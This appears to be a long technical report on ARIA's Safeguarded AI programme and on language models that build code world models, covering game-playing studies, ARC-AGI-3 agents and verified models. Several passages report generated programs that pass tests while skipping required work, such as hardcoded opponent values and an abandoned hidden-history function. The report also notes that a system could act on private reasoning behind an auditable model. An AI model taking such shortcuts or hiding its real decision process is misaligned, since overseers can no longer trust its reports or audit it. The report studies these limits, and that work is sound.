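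Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that the world-modelling side was "all theory for now", with nothing people could try out. He said a document of several hundred pages would appear in September and set out the mathematics for combining many existing kinds of model into large ones. ARIA's programme page showed no sign of it on 23 November. The document may be late or may have been published somewhere less prominent, but there is no public evidence yet that the theory is finished. Dalrymple said some people had started on the implementation, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027, which he described as on schedule.

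The most concrete piece of software Dalrymple mentioned is Kolm, which he called more a database than a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs that a machine can check). Kolm is meant to let very large numbers of AI agents work on one enormous proof, checking each part as they add it. It is also meant to exchange results with Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Lean users could use Kolm, and Kolm would accept theorems that Lean had already checked. Dalrymple said some code was on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, but stressed that the project was at a very early stage.

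In her thesis, Ammann argues that ordinary proof assistants may not be enough because they were designed for people, who write proofs as text files, one at a time. She wants a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, and that can add a fact without rechecking everything else. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its results later. The database would also keep failed attempts, with the counterexamples that defeated them, so that other agents could learn from them. Innovate UK Business Connect listed £14.2m for this infrastructure and the software people would use to access it. Projects would last 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

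### The pilots

ARIA's first-phase application teams come closest to the physical world. Dalrymple had set demanding criteria for choosing a domain. Scientists should already broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it well. Small disturbances should not dominate its behaviour, and the main difficulty should be its large number of components. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they select the domains where an explicit model is most likely to succeed, so a good result on a supply chain would be little evidence that the approach works for an ecosystem.

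ARIA's programme page features one pilot, SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and studies supply chains for biological medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people working in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and looked for the most promising uses of the approach. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

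SAILS is evidence that people in a regulated industry are interested, but not yet that AI can build the models. According to the first thesis, the early application teams would draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's other tools were ready, and ARIA does not report that AI wrote the models in SAILS. It also has not published figures on how well the models predict real deliveries, or any guarantee proved with them.

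A second pilot, at the University of Oxford, deals with the software that companies use to analyse and automate their business processes. University of Oxford (2025) announced that Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker would model these processes as sequences of steps with probabilities attached, then use PRISM, an existing verification toolset, to evaluate the AI against safety benchmarks. This extends the method to uncertain outcomes, but a business process is still easier to write down than a chemical plant because people design its steps and often keep records of them.

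### Two readings of the pivot

ARIA planned to spend £18m on specialised builders in the machine-learning phase, but cancelled the phase before awarding the money, after its director decided that general models would soon do much of the job. One interpretation is that this is an example of the bitter lesson, the idea that general methods eventually outperform specialised ones. If so, the programme was right to stop, and anyone who wants formal models at scale should use the best general model available.

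This is plausible, but the evidence for it is a forecast. Dalrymple cited a trend in general capabilities, measured largely on software tasks, but no comparison between a specialised builder and a general one at writing models of physical systems. The specialised builders would also have started from frontier models, so they were never a clear example of computation outperforming hand-built knowledge.

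On Sutton's view, it is also odd that the money went to tools whose foundations mathematicians are designing by hand. If general AI models improve fast enough to make specialised training unnecessary, they may soon design better modelling languages too. Dalrymple's answer is partly that AI systems should be able to extend the toolkit themselves. A stronger reason to keep people involved in the design is that they have to be able to read the formal models' assumptions. This helps with assurance but gives no reason to expect the formal models to be more accurate.

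Changing who builds the model-writing systems also has a drawback. ARIA could have kept its own systems at roughly human level, as it planned in the first thesis, but it cannot set such a limit on models that commercial companies train. Ammann acknowledges part of this problem by listing as open questions how much her approach can gain from AI systems whose alignment and reliability are uncertain, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

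The other reading is that the programme has left its most important claim untested. It cancelled the work that would have trained AI to write models of the physical world, and then the applications that would have used those models. Neither decision followed from a technical failure, so the cancellations are not evidence against the approach. But success in cybersecurity would not test the claim, because a program runs on a processor whose designers wrote down its rules. Hardware faults and hidden channels mean those rules don't capture everything the processor does, but they are still a far better starting point than anyone has for modelling a river or a factory.

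Dalrymple's proposed showcase, a verified firewall for critical infrastructure, illustrates the difference. It could usefully protect the connection between a control room and a power station. The proof would cover which messages get through, so it would not need a model of the grid's voltage, electricity demand or the weather.

Both readings can be right, but the second matters more for the proposal to respond to the bitter lesson by having AI build world models. Better general-purpose AI makes that proposal easier to test, but somebody still has to test it on a physical system. The programme is due to end in December 2027, and Ammann has left open whether ARIA will run another call for applications that year.

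## How does a language model build a formal model by search?

ARIA has not yet reported a formal model written by AI, but researchers elsewhere have had language models write many, mostly for games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from asking a language model directly what would happen next. A language model that answers that question is itself the world model, and it is opaque. If it instead writes a program to answer the question, the world model is the program, which people can read. Researchers call such a program a code world model.

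In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write code world models for ten games. A conventional planning program then used these models to choose moves. The researchers invented four of the games for the study, so Gemini could not have seen their source code. In five of the ten games, players cannot see some of the information, such as the opponent's cards.

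### Writing, testing and revising

The system first plays a few games with random moves and records every step: the state of the game, what each player could see, the legal moves, the move made and the rewards. Five recorded games were enough for the main experiments. The builder receives these records with a description of the game in English, and writes Python functions that

- list the legal moves in any state;
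- work out the next state after a move;
- calculate each player's reward;
- identify whose turn it is, or whether the game has ended;
- show what each player can see.

The program treats dice rolls and card deals as moves by an imaginary "chance" player. The rest of the program is deterministic, which makes it easy to test, because only one next state is correct once the roll or deal is known.

The water tank can be written in the same way if the weather is the chance player and its moves are the inflows. A first draft might look like this:

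```
def legal_inflows(level):
    return [0, 1, 2]

def next_level(level, inflow):
    if level > 8:                   # valve open
        return level + inflow - 2
    return level + inflow

def reward(level):
    return -1 if level > 9 else 0

def is_over(level):
    return level > 10               # the tank has overflowed
```

The system turns each recorded step into unit tests, which are small automatic checks that either pass or fail. This draft fails whenever the tank starts a step at exactly 8:

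```
start:     level 8, inflow 1
recorded:  next level 7
predicted: next level 9             FAILED
```

The system then sends the builder its own program, the failed test and the error message, with instructions to reason about the error before writing several new versions. In this example, the repair changes `level > 8` to `level >= 8`. The system tests the new version too, since a repair can break something that used to work.

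A program's transition accuracy is the share of tests it passes. The loop ends when a program reaches 100% or the system has called the language model 500 times. A program that scores 100% may still be wrong in the situations that matter most, because random play may never reach them.

### Which program to revise next

The simplest way to run the loop is as one long conversation. The system adds each new error message to the chat and prompts for another version. But if the first draft has a bad structure, the builder may use all its calls patching that draft.

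The alternative is to keep every program in a tree, where each revision is a child of the program it came from, and to choose which one to revise next. Always choosing the program that passes the most tests can have the same problem as the conversation. Revising every program the same number of times wastes model calls on poor ones. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, by Tang, Hu and colleagues, proposes a compromise called REx, which can be written in about ten lines of Python.

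For each program, let h be the share of tests it passes and N the number of times the builder has revised it without producing a fully correct program. C is a constant that sets how much weight the test score gets. REx draws a random number θ for each program,

θ ~ Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N),

and revises the program with the highest draw. The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and here it represents a guess about how likely the next revision is to pass every test. Its mean is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N). (The paper prints 2C instead of C in the denominator, but the two parameters of the distribution add up to 2 + C + N.) A high test score raises the guess, while each failed revision lowers it.

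Suppose that program A passes 80% of its tests, program B passes 40%, and the builder has revised neither. With C = 5, the value in the DeepMind study, A's draw comes from Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71, and B's from Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 0.43. B's draw is higher about 12% of the time, so the system usually revises A but occasionally tries B. If five revisions of A fail, A's distribution becomes Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 0.42, and the system then chooses B about 52% of the time. With C = 20, which Tang and colleagues found to work well on all their harder problems, A would need 20 failed revisions before its mean fell below B's.

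This example leaves out the new programs that revising A would have added to the pool. Each new program starts with its own score and no recorded failures. The pool also contains an empty program, and revising it means writing a program from scratch.

REx uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given what is known so far. REx never rules a program out completely, but it rarely chooses programs that have failed many times.

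Tang and colleagues compared REx with simpler strategies on three kinds of problem. REx needed about half as many calls on hard competition programming, and between a half and a fifth as many to find loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a program goes round a loop, like the tank's boundary at 9. REx found valid invariants for 73.7% of the loops, compared with 60.5% for a specialised solver whose designers had chosen its features separately for each problem. This is a small example of the pattern Sutton describes. But given enough calls, REx solved only modestly more problems than the simpler strategies did, and it saved no calls on easy programming problems. Tang and colleagues expect progress on the hardest problems to come mainly from better language models.

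The DeepMind results give little reason to prefer a tree for simple games. In the five games without hidden information, both methods produced programs that passed every training test. Lehrach and colleagues report that the tree averaged 5.7 calls per game and the conversation 5.0, and that the conversation's backgammon program was very slightly more accurate. These figures do not support their statement that the tree was more accurate and needed fewer calls. The researchers used the tree for the other experiments because it can backtrack.

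*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) may explain why a plain conversation works so well. It argues that a language model revising its code from a history of errors already approximates Thompson sampling, because the model has learned from software repositories where failed attempts precede a working solution. The evidence, which is indirect, is that the generated programs stay varied but become more settled over successive rounds.

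Newer methods use more information than REx. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) notes that REx and several successors choose between programs by their scores and search statistics, and that one successor also accounts for the remaining budget. Its own method, CodeTriage, learns to assess the content of a proposed edit before making a call to try it.

Two groups developed code world models independently in 2024. Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built WorldCoder, which learned the rules of simple grid worlds by acting in them and used Thompson sampling to choose which program to revise. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) introduced GIF-MCTS and tested it on 18 simulated control and physics tasks, all deterministic and with nothing hidden. At each point in its tree, GIF-MCTS can continue a partial program, improve a complete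 one that makes a wrong prediction, or fix one that crashes. A crashing program would normally score zero and be abandoned, so the search gives it a temporary score while the builder makes up to three attempts to fix it. Correct predictions of the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended each count for a third of a program's score on a step. On this benchmark, GIF-MCTS performed at least as well as WorldCoder.

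### Using the program to plan

Once it has an accepted program, the DeepMind system chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The planner uses the program to simulate a sequence of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the position's value by playing ten random games from there. It then updates the average result of every move that led to that position. After 1,000 such simulations, it makes the move that looks best.

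For generalised tic-tac-toe and bargaining, the system replaced the random games with a scoring function written by Gemini. The recorded games cannot be used to check whether such a function is right, so the system generated several and held a tournament between them inside the generated model.

The planner chooses the moves, so the language model does not have to play well. If the program is correct, running more simulations brings play closer to the best possible. The method searches first for the program and then for the moves.

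The program can also be used to train neural networks. Lehrach and colleagues trained small ones for 10 million steps inside the generated programs. In games with no hidden information, these networks mostly lost to the planner, but they could choose moves without searching.

### Inferring what a player cannot see

To simulate a card game, a planner must assume something about the opponent's cards. In Leduc poker, for example, each player holds one private card from a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. The builder therefore writes an extra function that takes everything a player has seen and done and returns one complete history, including the deal, that is consistent with it.

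The system tests this function by replaying the returned history through the model and checking that the player sees and does exactly what the record shows. A history that passes is possible according to the model, but the function may still return some histories far too often and others never. For example, when the player holds a king, the function might always return a history in which the opponent has a jack, which is possible but too optimistic. At each turn, the system tries up to ten times to find a history that fits.

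The planner begins each simulation from a history generated this way. It combines its statistics for situations that the player cannot tell apart, so its choices can't depend on which card the opponent holds.

In the main experiments, the builder learned from recorded games that revealed all the cards, although the system never saw hidden cards while playing. Lehrach and colleagues call this "open deck" learning. They also tried "closed deck" learning, in which the builder sees only one player's observations and actions, even after the game is over.

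The system then has no hidden states to compare with the model's predictions, so it can check only that the inferred history, replayed through the model, reproduces what the player saw. It also plays the generated game with random moves to check that the game runs without errors and ends within 1,000 steps. A model could still pass these tests with the wrong rules for the hidden parts of the game, so the method relies on the English rules and the required set of functions to prevent this.

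Any history that passes therefore sets a lower limit on the probability that the model gives to the player's observations. Suppose the player in Leduc poker sees a king, and the function infers that the opponent has a queen. The model gives this deal a probability of 2/6 × 2/5, or about 13%. The probability of seeing a king must be at least that high, and it is 2/6, or about 33%.

The programs published with the paper show how a wrong assumption can pass these tests. In the bargaining game, two players divide a pool of items that they value differently, and neither knows the other's values. The inference function in the closed-deck program always sets the opponent's values for the three kinds of item to 3, 3 and 4, with a comment in the code that they are fixed "for reproducibility". The tests cannot catch this because a player's observations never include the opponent's values.

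The open-deck program has a less obvious fault. Its inference function draws each of the opponent's values at random between 0 and 10, but in the program's own list of possible starting deals, the items in the pool are always worth a total of 10 to each player. The planner therefore runs many simulations with opponent values that could not occur.

A reader who knows the game can easily see and correct both mistakes. This is an advantage over an opaque model, though each program is only a few hundred lines long.

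### Results in ten games

Lehrach and colleagues built five programs for each game and chose one at random for each match. In the games with hidden information, they first had the five play each other and rejected the clear losers. They tested the programs on 10,000 new steps from games between random players and planners that knew the true rules. The table gives the average share of tests passed on these steps and the average number of calls to Gemini. The match results combine 100 games in each seat, and those for games with hidden information are for programs built with open-deck learning.

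| Game | Accuracy on new steps | Calls | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Against a planner with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2 | 5 won, 195 drawn | 200 drawn |
| Connect four | 100% | 2 | 200 won | 97 won, 103 lost |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 17 | 200 won, all by forfeit | 15 won, 185 lost |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 2 | 182 won, 17 lost, 1 drawn | 125 won, 75 lost |
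| Generalised chess (new) | 100% | 5 | 200 won, 189 by forfeit | 67 won, 60 lost, 73 drawn |
| Bargaining (hidden) | 98% | 23 | 8.9 points to 4.0 | 7.8 points to 5.4 |
| Leduc poker (hidden) | 99.8% | 4 | gained 0.8 per game | lost 0.2 per game |
| Gin rummy (hidden) | 75% | 500 | Gemini forfeited 99% or more | forfeited 94% |
| Quadranto (new, hidden) | 100% | 6 | 166 won, 26 lost, 8 drawn | 17 won, 10 lost, 173 drawn |
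| Hand of war (new, hidden) | 98% | 144 | 68 won, 118 lost, 14 drawn | 51 won, 133 lost, 16 drawn |

The new games give the best evidence that the builder was not just remembering published code. Generalised chess has a 5×5 board and pieces with unfamiliar moves, yet five calls were enough to produce a program that made no errors on the new steps. But the English description listed every piece and its moves, so the builder's main task was to translate the rules into code, using the recorded games to catch mistakes.

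Bargaining is an exception. Its "rules" were general advice on haggling, such as starting with a strong opening offer and remaining respectful, and didn't include the turn limit or how to score a deal. The builder still reached 98% accuracy. It may have inferred the rules from five recorded games, or it may have learned them in training, since code for this game is public.

In backgammon, high accuracy on recorded steps did not guarantee good play. The generated program was almost perfectly accurate but lost 185 of 200 games to a planner with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, which is reasonable for the other four but plainly wrong for backgammon. The cause of the losses is unclear. Their tests check the result of each roll but not the probability the program assigns to each roll, so they could miss an error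 in the odds. Such an error seems unlikely to explain so many losses, though.

The method failed at gin rummy. After 500 calls the builder had no program that passed the training tests, and accuracy on new steps was 75% (79% in the paper's text). The researchers blame the complicated end of each round. One player ends it by laying out combinations of cards, the other may add spare cards to them, and the score depends on the cards each has left over, with possible bonuses. The system counts as beating Gemini only because Gemini nearly always forfeited first. Every average score reported for this game is exactly what forfeits worth 123 points each would produce, so neither side gained on balance from playing the cards. The system lost slightly to an opponent that moved at random.

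The system lost to Gemini only at Hand of war, in which players choose cards from a small hand and the higher card wins. It also lost to a random player, 119 games to 66, although its model of the rules was 98% accurate. The function that infers hidden cards is a likely cause. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler one that guesses only the current state instead of the whole history, the system beat the random player 122 games to 52.

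With the closed deck, the inferred histories were less reliable. In bargaining, they matched the player's observations in only 67% of tests on new games, compared with 100% for the open deck. The system's average score against Gemini fell from 8.9 to 7.1, while Gemini's rose from 4.0 to 6.5. In gin rummy, the system passed less than 10% of the tests on new games. Lehrach and colleagues say that the closed-deck system still beat or matched Gemini, but it lost at gin rummy when its results in the two seats were averaged. At Hand of war, it did better than with the open deck and beat Gemini. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the builder could use simpler states when it didn't have to reproduce the real ones.

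### What the comparison with Gemini leaves open

Lehrach and colleagues report that their system, which combines a generated model with a planner, matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine out of ten games. Gemini had the same rules and recorded games but chose each move directly, while the system's planner ran 1,000 simulations per move. The comparison therefore does not separate the value of the generated model from the value of the search.

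Many of the wins also came from Gemini's illegal moves. The researchers did not give players a list of legal moves, and Gemini forfeited all its backgammon games and nearly all its games of generalised chess and gin rummy. A program much simpler than a code world model can prevent this. *AutoHarness* (Lou et al., 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a chess competition. Flash then wrote code that blocked every illegal move in 145 other games, and with this help it outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A function that recognises legal moves is one part of a code world model, so this result gives some support to having AI write explicit rules. But it also means a few of the nine results might change if Gemini were given that function alone.

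The planner with the true rules is a better test of the generated models, since both sides search in the same way. The two performed about equally at connect four and generalised chess. The generated model did better at bargaining and generalised tic-tac-toe, where it also had a scoring function that its opponent lacked. It did much worse at backgammon, gin rummy and Hand of war. The study did not include a planner that searches through an opaque learned model, which would be the natural comparison for testing whether readable models can perform as well as opaque ones.

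Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer a strong baseline. Newer language models would probably choose better moves directly, but they would also write better programs, so the 2025 results do not show which approach would work better today.

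## Do the models improve with more compute, and how do they compare with opaque ones?

Lehrach and colleagues used a single builder and gave it an English description of each game, so their results can't show whether a stronger builder writes better models, or whether a builder can work out rules it hasn't been told. Rodionov (2026) tested both in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game runs on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has six to ten levels. The player has to discover what the actions do and how to win.

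For each completed level, the scoring program divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result, so an agent that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight, so an agent that solves only the first of six levels gets at most 1/21 of the marks, or about 5%. An agent can therefore avoid losing marks by trying things out in a model of the game, which uses no actions, instead of in the game itself.

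### Learning the rules of unknown games

Rodionov's agent is a language model running in Codex, an OpenAI program that lets it edit files and run code. It starts each game with empty templates and some helper programs. As in the DeepMind study, the agent writes a code world model, tests it against every recorded step and plans with it. Unlike in that study, the tests compare whole screens, cell by cell. A fixed script also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the code. A plan executor carries out the agent's plans in the real game and stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction.

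The simplification step matters because many programs fit a short record. A tank model might have one rule for draining at level 8 and another for draining at level 9. Merging them gives a single rule for level 8 and above, which may still hold at levels the agent has not seen.

GPT-5.4 solved 8 of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 41.29%. GPT-5.5 solved 15, with a mean score of 58.12%. Both used the same prompts and no code written for particular games. The results therefore improved without a redesign of the method, which is the kind of improvement the first test requires.

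The gain was uneven across games. On one game the score fell from 100% with GPT-5.4 to 57.80% with GPT-5.5, and on another, GPT-5.4 solved four of six levels and GPT-5.5 solved none. Each builder played each game once, so luck may explain some of this. Technical failures also cut short ten GPT-5.4 runs and seven GPT-5.5 runs, which may have widened the gap between the two. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it. He had no access to the private games, and he did most of the development on one public game.

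### How much the explicit model contributes

A better builder could also play better without writing a model. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of a rebuilt agent. The simplest only has to keep a written description of the game. The second must also maintain a code model and a planner, with no fixed format. The third adds the prompts to simplify, and the fourth adds the templates and the exact replay check. Rodionov ran each version with two builders at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the language model thinks before it acts. The table gives mean scores on the public games, in per cent.

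| Builder and effort | Text only | Code model | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Averaged over the four versions, the stronger builder adds about 24 points and the extra effort about 14. Requiring the agent to maintain a code model, without the other two measures, lowers the score in three of the four settings. Using all three measures gives the highest score in every setting, on average about 7 points above the text-only agent. Rodionov repeated all 25 games if a technical failure ruined one, so interruptions can't explain the gap between the builders.

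The text-only agent could still write short Python scripts and throw them away, so these numbers don't compare working with code to working without it. They also measure how well the agents played. Rodionov does not report how accurately the finished programs predict situations the agent never encountered, so the evidence that the models themselves improve is indirect.

The verified agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as the text-only agent, when tokens are weighted by their relative price. More thinking was a much more efficient use of tokens than verification. With GPT-5.5, the text-only agent at extra high effort scored 72.5% using 68 million weighted tokens, while the verified agent at high effort scored 65.6% using 205 million.

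Later runs used GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verified agent completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0%, while the text-only agent left five levels unsolved and scored 92.3%. At maximum effort, both agents completed every level. The verified agent scored 98.8%, and the text-only agent scored 96.0% with less than a third as many tokens. OpenAI released this model after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

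Requiring a code model looks less and less worthwhile at these scores for someone who only wants to win. But the proposal needs such a model as the subject of its proofs. For that purpose the results are encouraging, because in all six comparisons the agent with a checked, readable model did at least as well as the agent without one, though at two to three and a half times the cost.

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, reached a similar result with an agent that doesn't have to write a model. It gets a complete log of its actions and the resulting screens, with ordinary tools for searching it. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, it scored 41.2%. Rodionov's first agent scored 45.1% when they applied the same limit to his published runs, but it used 5.8 times as many tokens. Without the log, their agent scored 18 points lower on average across several language models.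 On these games, giving an agent a good memory may help more than requiring it to write a world model.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) report a much larger gain in *OPINE-World*, where their system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5% to 78.40%. The system combines a Python model, written hypotheses and estimates of how well it has tested each action's effect. But the 1.5% is the language model's score on its own, so some of the gain may come from being able to run code. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20% as a plain coding agent with neither a log nor a required model. Courtis and colleagues provide a more informative comparison by removing the part of their system that steers the agent towards poorly tested effects, which lowered the score by 20 points.

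### General systems on the same benchmark

ARC Prize reserves a separate, semi-private set of games for its official scores. The best frontier model scored 0.50% on that set in March 2026. GPT-5.5, the builder in Rodionov's better run, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

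Comparing these figures with Rodionov's does not show that code models raised GPT-5.5 from 0.43% to 58%. The public games are an easier demonstration set. More importantly, the official figures come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a language model to a task. This one provides no coding tools, only notes that the model chooses to carry forward.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, and scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. When OpenAI let the model keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories, the public score rose to 38.3%. Rodionov's text-only agent scored 96.0% on the same games with the same model. Switching from the official harness to Rodionov's therefore raised the public score by more than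 80 points, compared with a difference of 5.5 points between the official and public games.

OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize also found that the harness had a large effect. When ARC Prize's harness preserved Astra's private reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games.

Opaque reasoning also improves with more compute. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Oddly, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 for the whole test.

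Astra wrote down some of what it learned without being told to build a world model. On the Standard harness it kept notes in its own shorthand, listing the positions of objects, the controls that move them and the steps still to take. A patient reader could follow much of this, but no program can run or test the notes. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could execute code and wrote game models, planners and small software libraries. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what had happened. Fox and colleagues saw Claude Fable 5 do much the same. It wrote a simulator of a game, replayed the log through it and revised a rule that did not fit the log.

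This supports the reply to the bitter lesson in one respect. Strong general systems seem to write explicit models when they have somewhere to run code, so designers may not have to force them to. But Astra's near-perfect official score relied on private reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. A system may also write a readable model and then choose its moves in some other way, and people would then learn little about the system by auditing the model.

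### Small errors over many steps

Advocates of code models have another argument against opaque ones, which concerns long predictions. Suppose a predictor makes a mistake with probability e at each step, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from one. It then stays exact for t steps with probability

(1 − e)^t.

With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of an exact prediction drops below a half after 35 steps and is about 13% after 100. Dalrymple and colleagues' safety bound has the same form.

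A program, by contrast, is exact over any number of steps until it applies a wrong rule. The faulty tank program in the previous section, for instance, is exact until a step starts at level 8. A program with 98% transition accuracy might therefore predict thousands of steps correctly or go wrong on the third, depending on which states the system reaches.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compares formal models with opaque ones in three small worlds that the researchers wrote by hand. One world simulates a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. Qwen2.5 7B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, wrote one program for each world from rules in English. The programs predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly. When the same language model predicted each next state directly, it got none of the 24 right.

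The second figure is weak evidence about opaque models in general, because the one tested here was so inaccurate. In the software-team world, about 60% of its single predictions were wrong, so its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right was about one in 90 million. A better predictor would stay correct for longer, but its chance of having made no errors would also fall with each step.

Many tasks also don't need exact predictions. If a tank operator wants to know whether the level will pass 9, a forecast that is off by a tenth of a unit may be good enough. In the software-team world, though, the language model's errors did affect decisions. A planner that looked ahead with the generated program scored 7.5 points, the same as with the true rules. A planner that used the language model's predictions scored 0, while random actions earned 3.8. This comparison is rough, because cost limited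 the second planner to two steps of lookahead instead of three, and the software treated any reply it could not read as "nothing changes".

The program also had an advantage in these tests because its builder had the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues removed this advantage by giving the builder and a small neural network the same 1,000 recorded steps and no rules. The builder's program was right on 43% of test cases and the network on 40%. When they multiplied the quantities in the test cases by ten, the program was still right on 43% of them and the network on none.

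This is their fairest comparison, and it suggests that the main advantage of code is extrapolation. The rule "next level = level + inflow" works for 100 units as well as for 10, while a network fitted to small tanks may give arbitrary predictions for a large one. But code extrapolates correctly only where its rule still holds. A program that had learned only this rule would predict a level of 15 in a tank that holds 10.

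Several of the researchers work for Quome, the company that publishes the OpenWorld software used in the study. The researchers had Claude run the experiments and draft the paper under their direction. They report 79 experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the weaker results may be due to chance. The difference between 24 exact sequences and none is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from three toy worlds.

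### Where a bigger builder is not enough

The same study found that the 7B builder's accuracy fell sharply as the worlds became more complex. The researchers asked it to write worlds as programs, with increasing numbers of interacting rules, all stated in English. The programs were right on every test case when there were four rules, but on only 53% with eight, 25% with twelve and 15% with sixteen. Each figure is an average over just three programs.

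A power grid has far more than eight interacting rules, but that limit comes from one small builder that had to write everything as a single function. In work by Lehrach and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, wrote complete board games but failed at gin rummy. Schwoebel and colleagues suggest having the builder write a separate small program for each rule and then combining the programs, which resembles the assume-guarantee reasoning that Dalrymple recommends for proofs.

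Missing data is a different problem, and larger builders did not solve it. When the researchers repeated the test without rules, a 30B coding model scored 33% and a 20B reasoning model scored 43%, no better than the original 7B model. The 30B coding model reproduced the recorded steps best but did no better on new ones.

The software-team world shows why. At certain steps, the number of bugs grows by a quarter of the technical debt, rounded down. While the debt stays below 4, this rule adds none, and the record would look the same if the true fraction were a fifth or a tenth. Random actions rarely let the debt grow large enough to tell these rules apart.

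Better-chosen actions did help. The researchers listed 108 possible versions of the rules and compared two ways of finding the right one. An agent that acted at random needed 14.7 steps on average and never settled two of the five cases. An agent that chose actions to separate the remaining candidates needed 11.2 steps and settled all five. This is consistent with the 20-point drop that Courtis and colleagues saw when they removed directed exploration.

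More computation can therefore improve a model partly by helping the agent choose what to observe next, which Sutton would presumably welcome. But the agent must be allowed to experiment. It can let the debt grow in a game to see what happens, but nobody will let it black out a city to learn how the protective relays respond.

### Training the builder

Developers can also use compute to train a model, which need not be the one that builds the formal models. Schwoebel and colleagues used code worlds to produce training data for ordinary language models. They trained models on 60 simulated medical specialties, each with its own links between diseases and symptoms, and tested them on specialties they had not seen. A model with half a billion parameters improved from 37% to 66% correct diagnoses. A model with 32 billion parameters improved only from 78% to 81%, which may be noise. In a related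 experiment, the benefit shrank steadily as the researchers replaced more of the training answers with wrong ones. Accurate formal models can thus help train better opaque ones, but nobody can audit the resulting network line by line.

In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write programs that model games. They first showed it good programs for 23 games, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each automatic check its programs passed. On seven other games, where each model had one attempt to write the program, Qwen's average score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%. GPT-4o, a much larger and by now old general model, scored 66.7% without this training.

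Easy checks, such as whether the program runs without crashing, inflate the averages. On the checks of the games' rules, the trained builder improved from 8.5% to 14.4%, while GPT-4o scored 33.8%. On the checks of hidden information, the trained builder improved from 3.3% to 5.3%. In several programs it left a comment calling the function for reconstructing hidden events too difficult, and wrote a simpler function that did not reconstruct them. A language model wrote the test cases for the rules, so some of those test cases may be wrong, and nobody tried playing with the finished programs.

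Some gains were larger. The trained builder rose from 1.6% to 20.8% on the rules of generalised chess, and on Y, a board game about connecting three sides, it overtook GPT-4o, scoring 34.4% to GPT-4o's 19.2%. Serapio and colleagues trained only one small model on 23 games, so they cannot show how far such training would go.

The study is still the closest in this report to the evidence ARIA lacked when it cancelled its specialised builders. A larger general model beat a small specialised one, as Dalrymple expected. But ARIA had planned to start from frontier models, so the useful test would compare a frontier model that had specialised training with the same model without it.

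## Does passing its tests show that a model is right?

A stronger builder writes programs that pass more of their acceptance tests, but a test can miss a rule that never comes up in the record. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures how likely a test is to miss such a rule and how much harm results.

### A rule that random play seldom triggers

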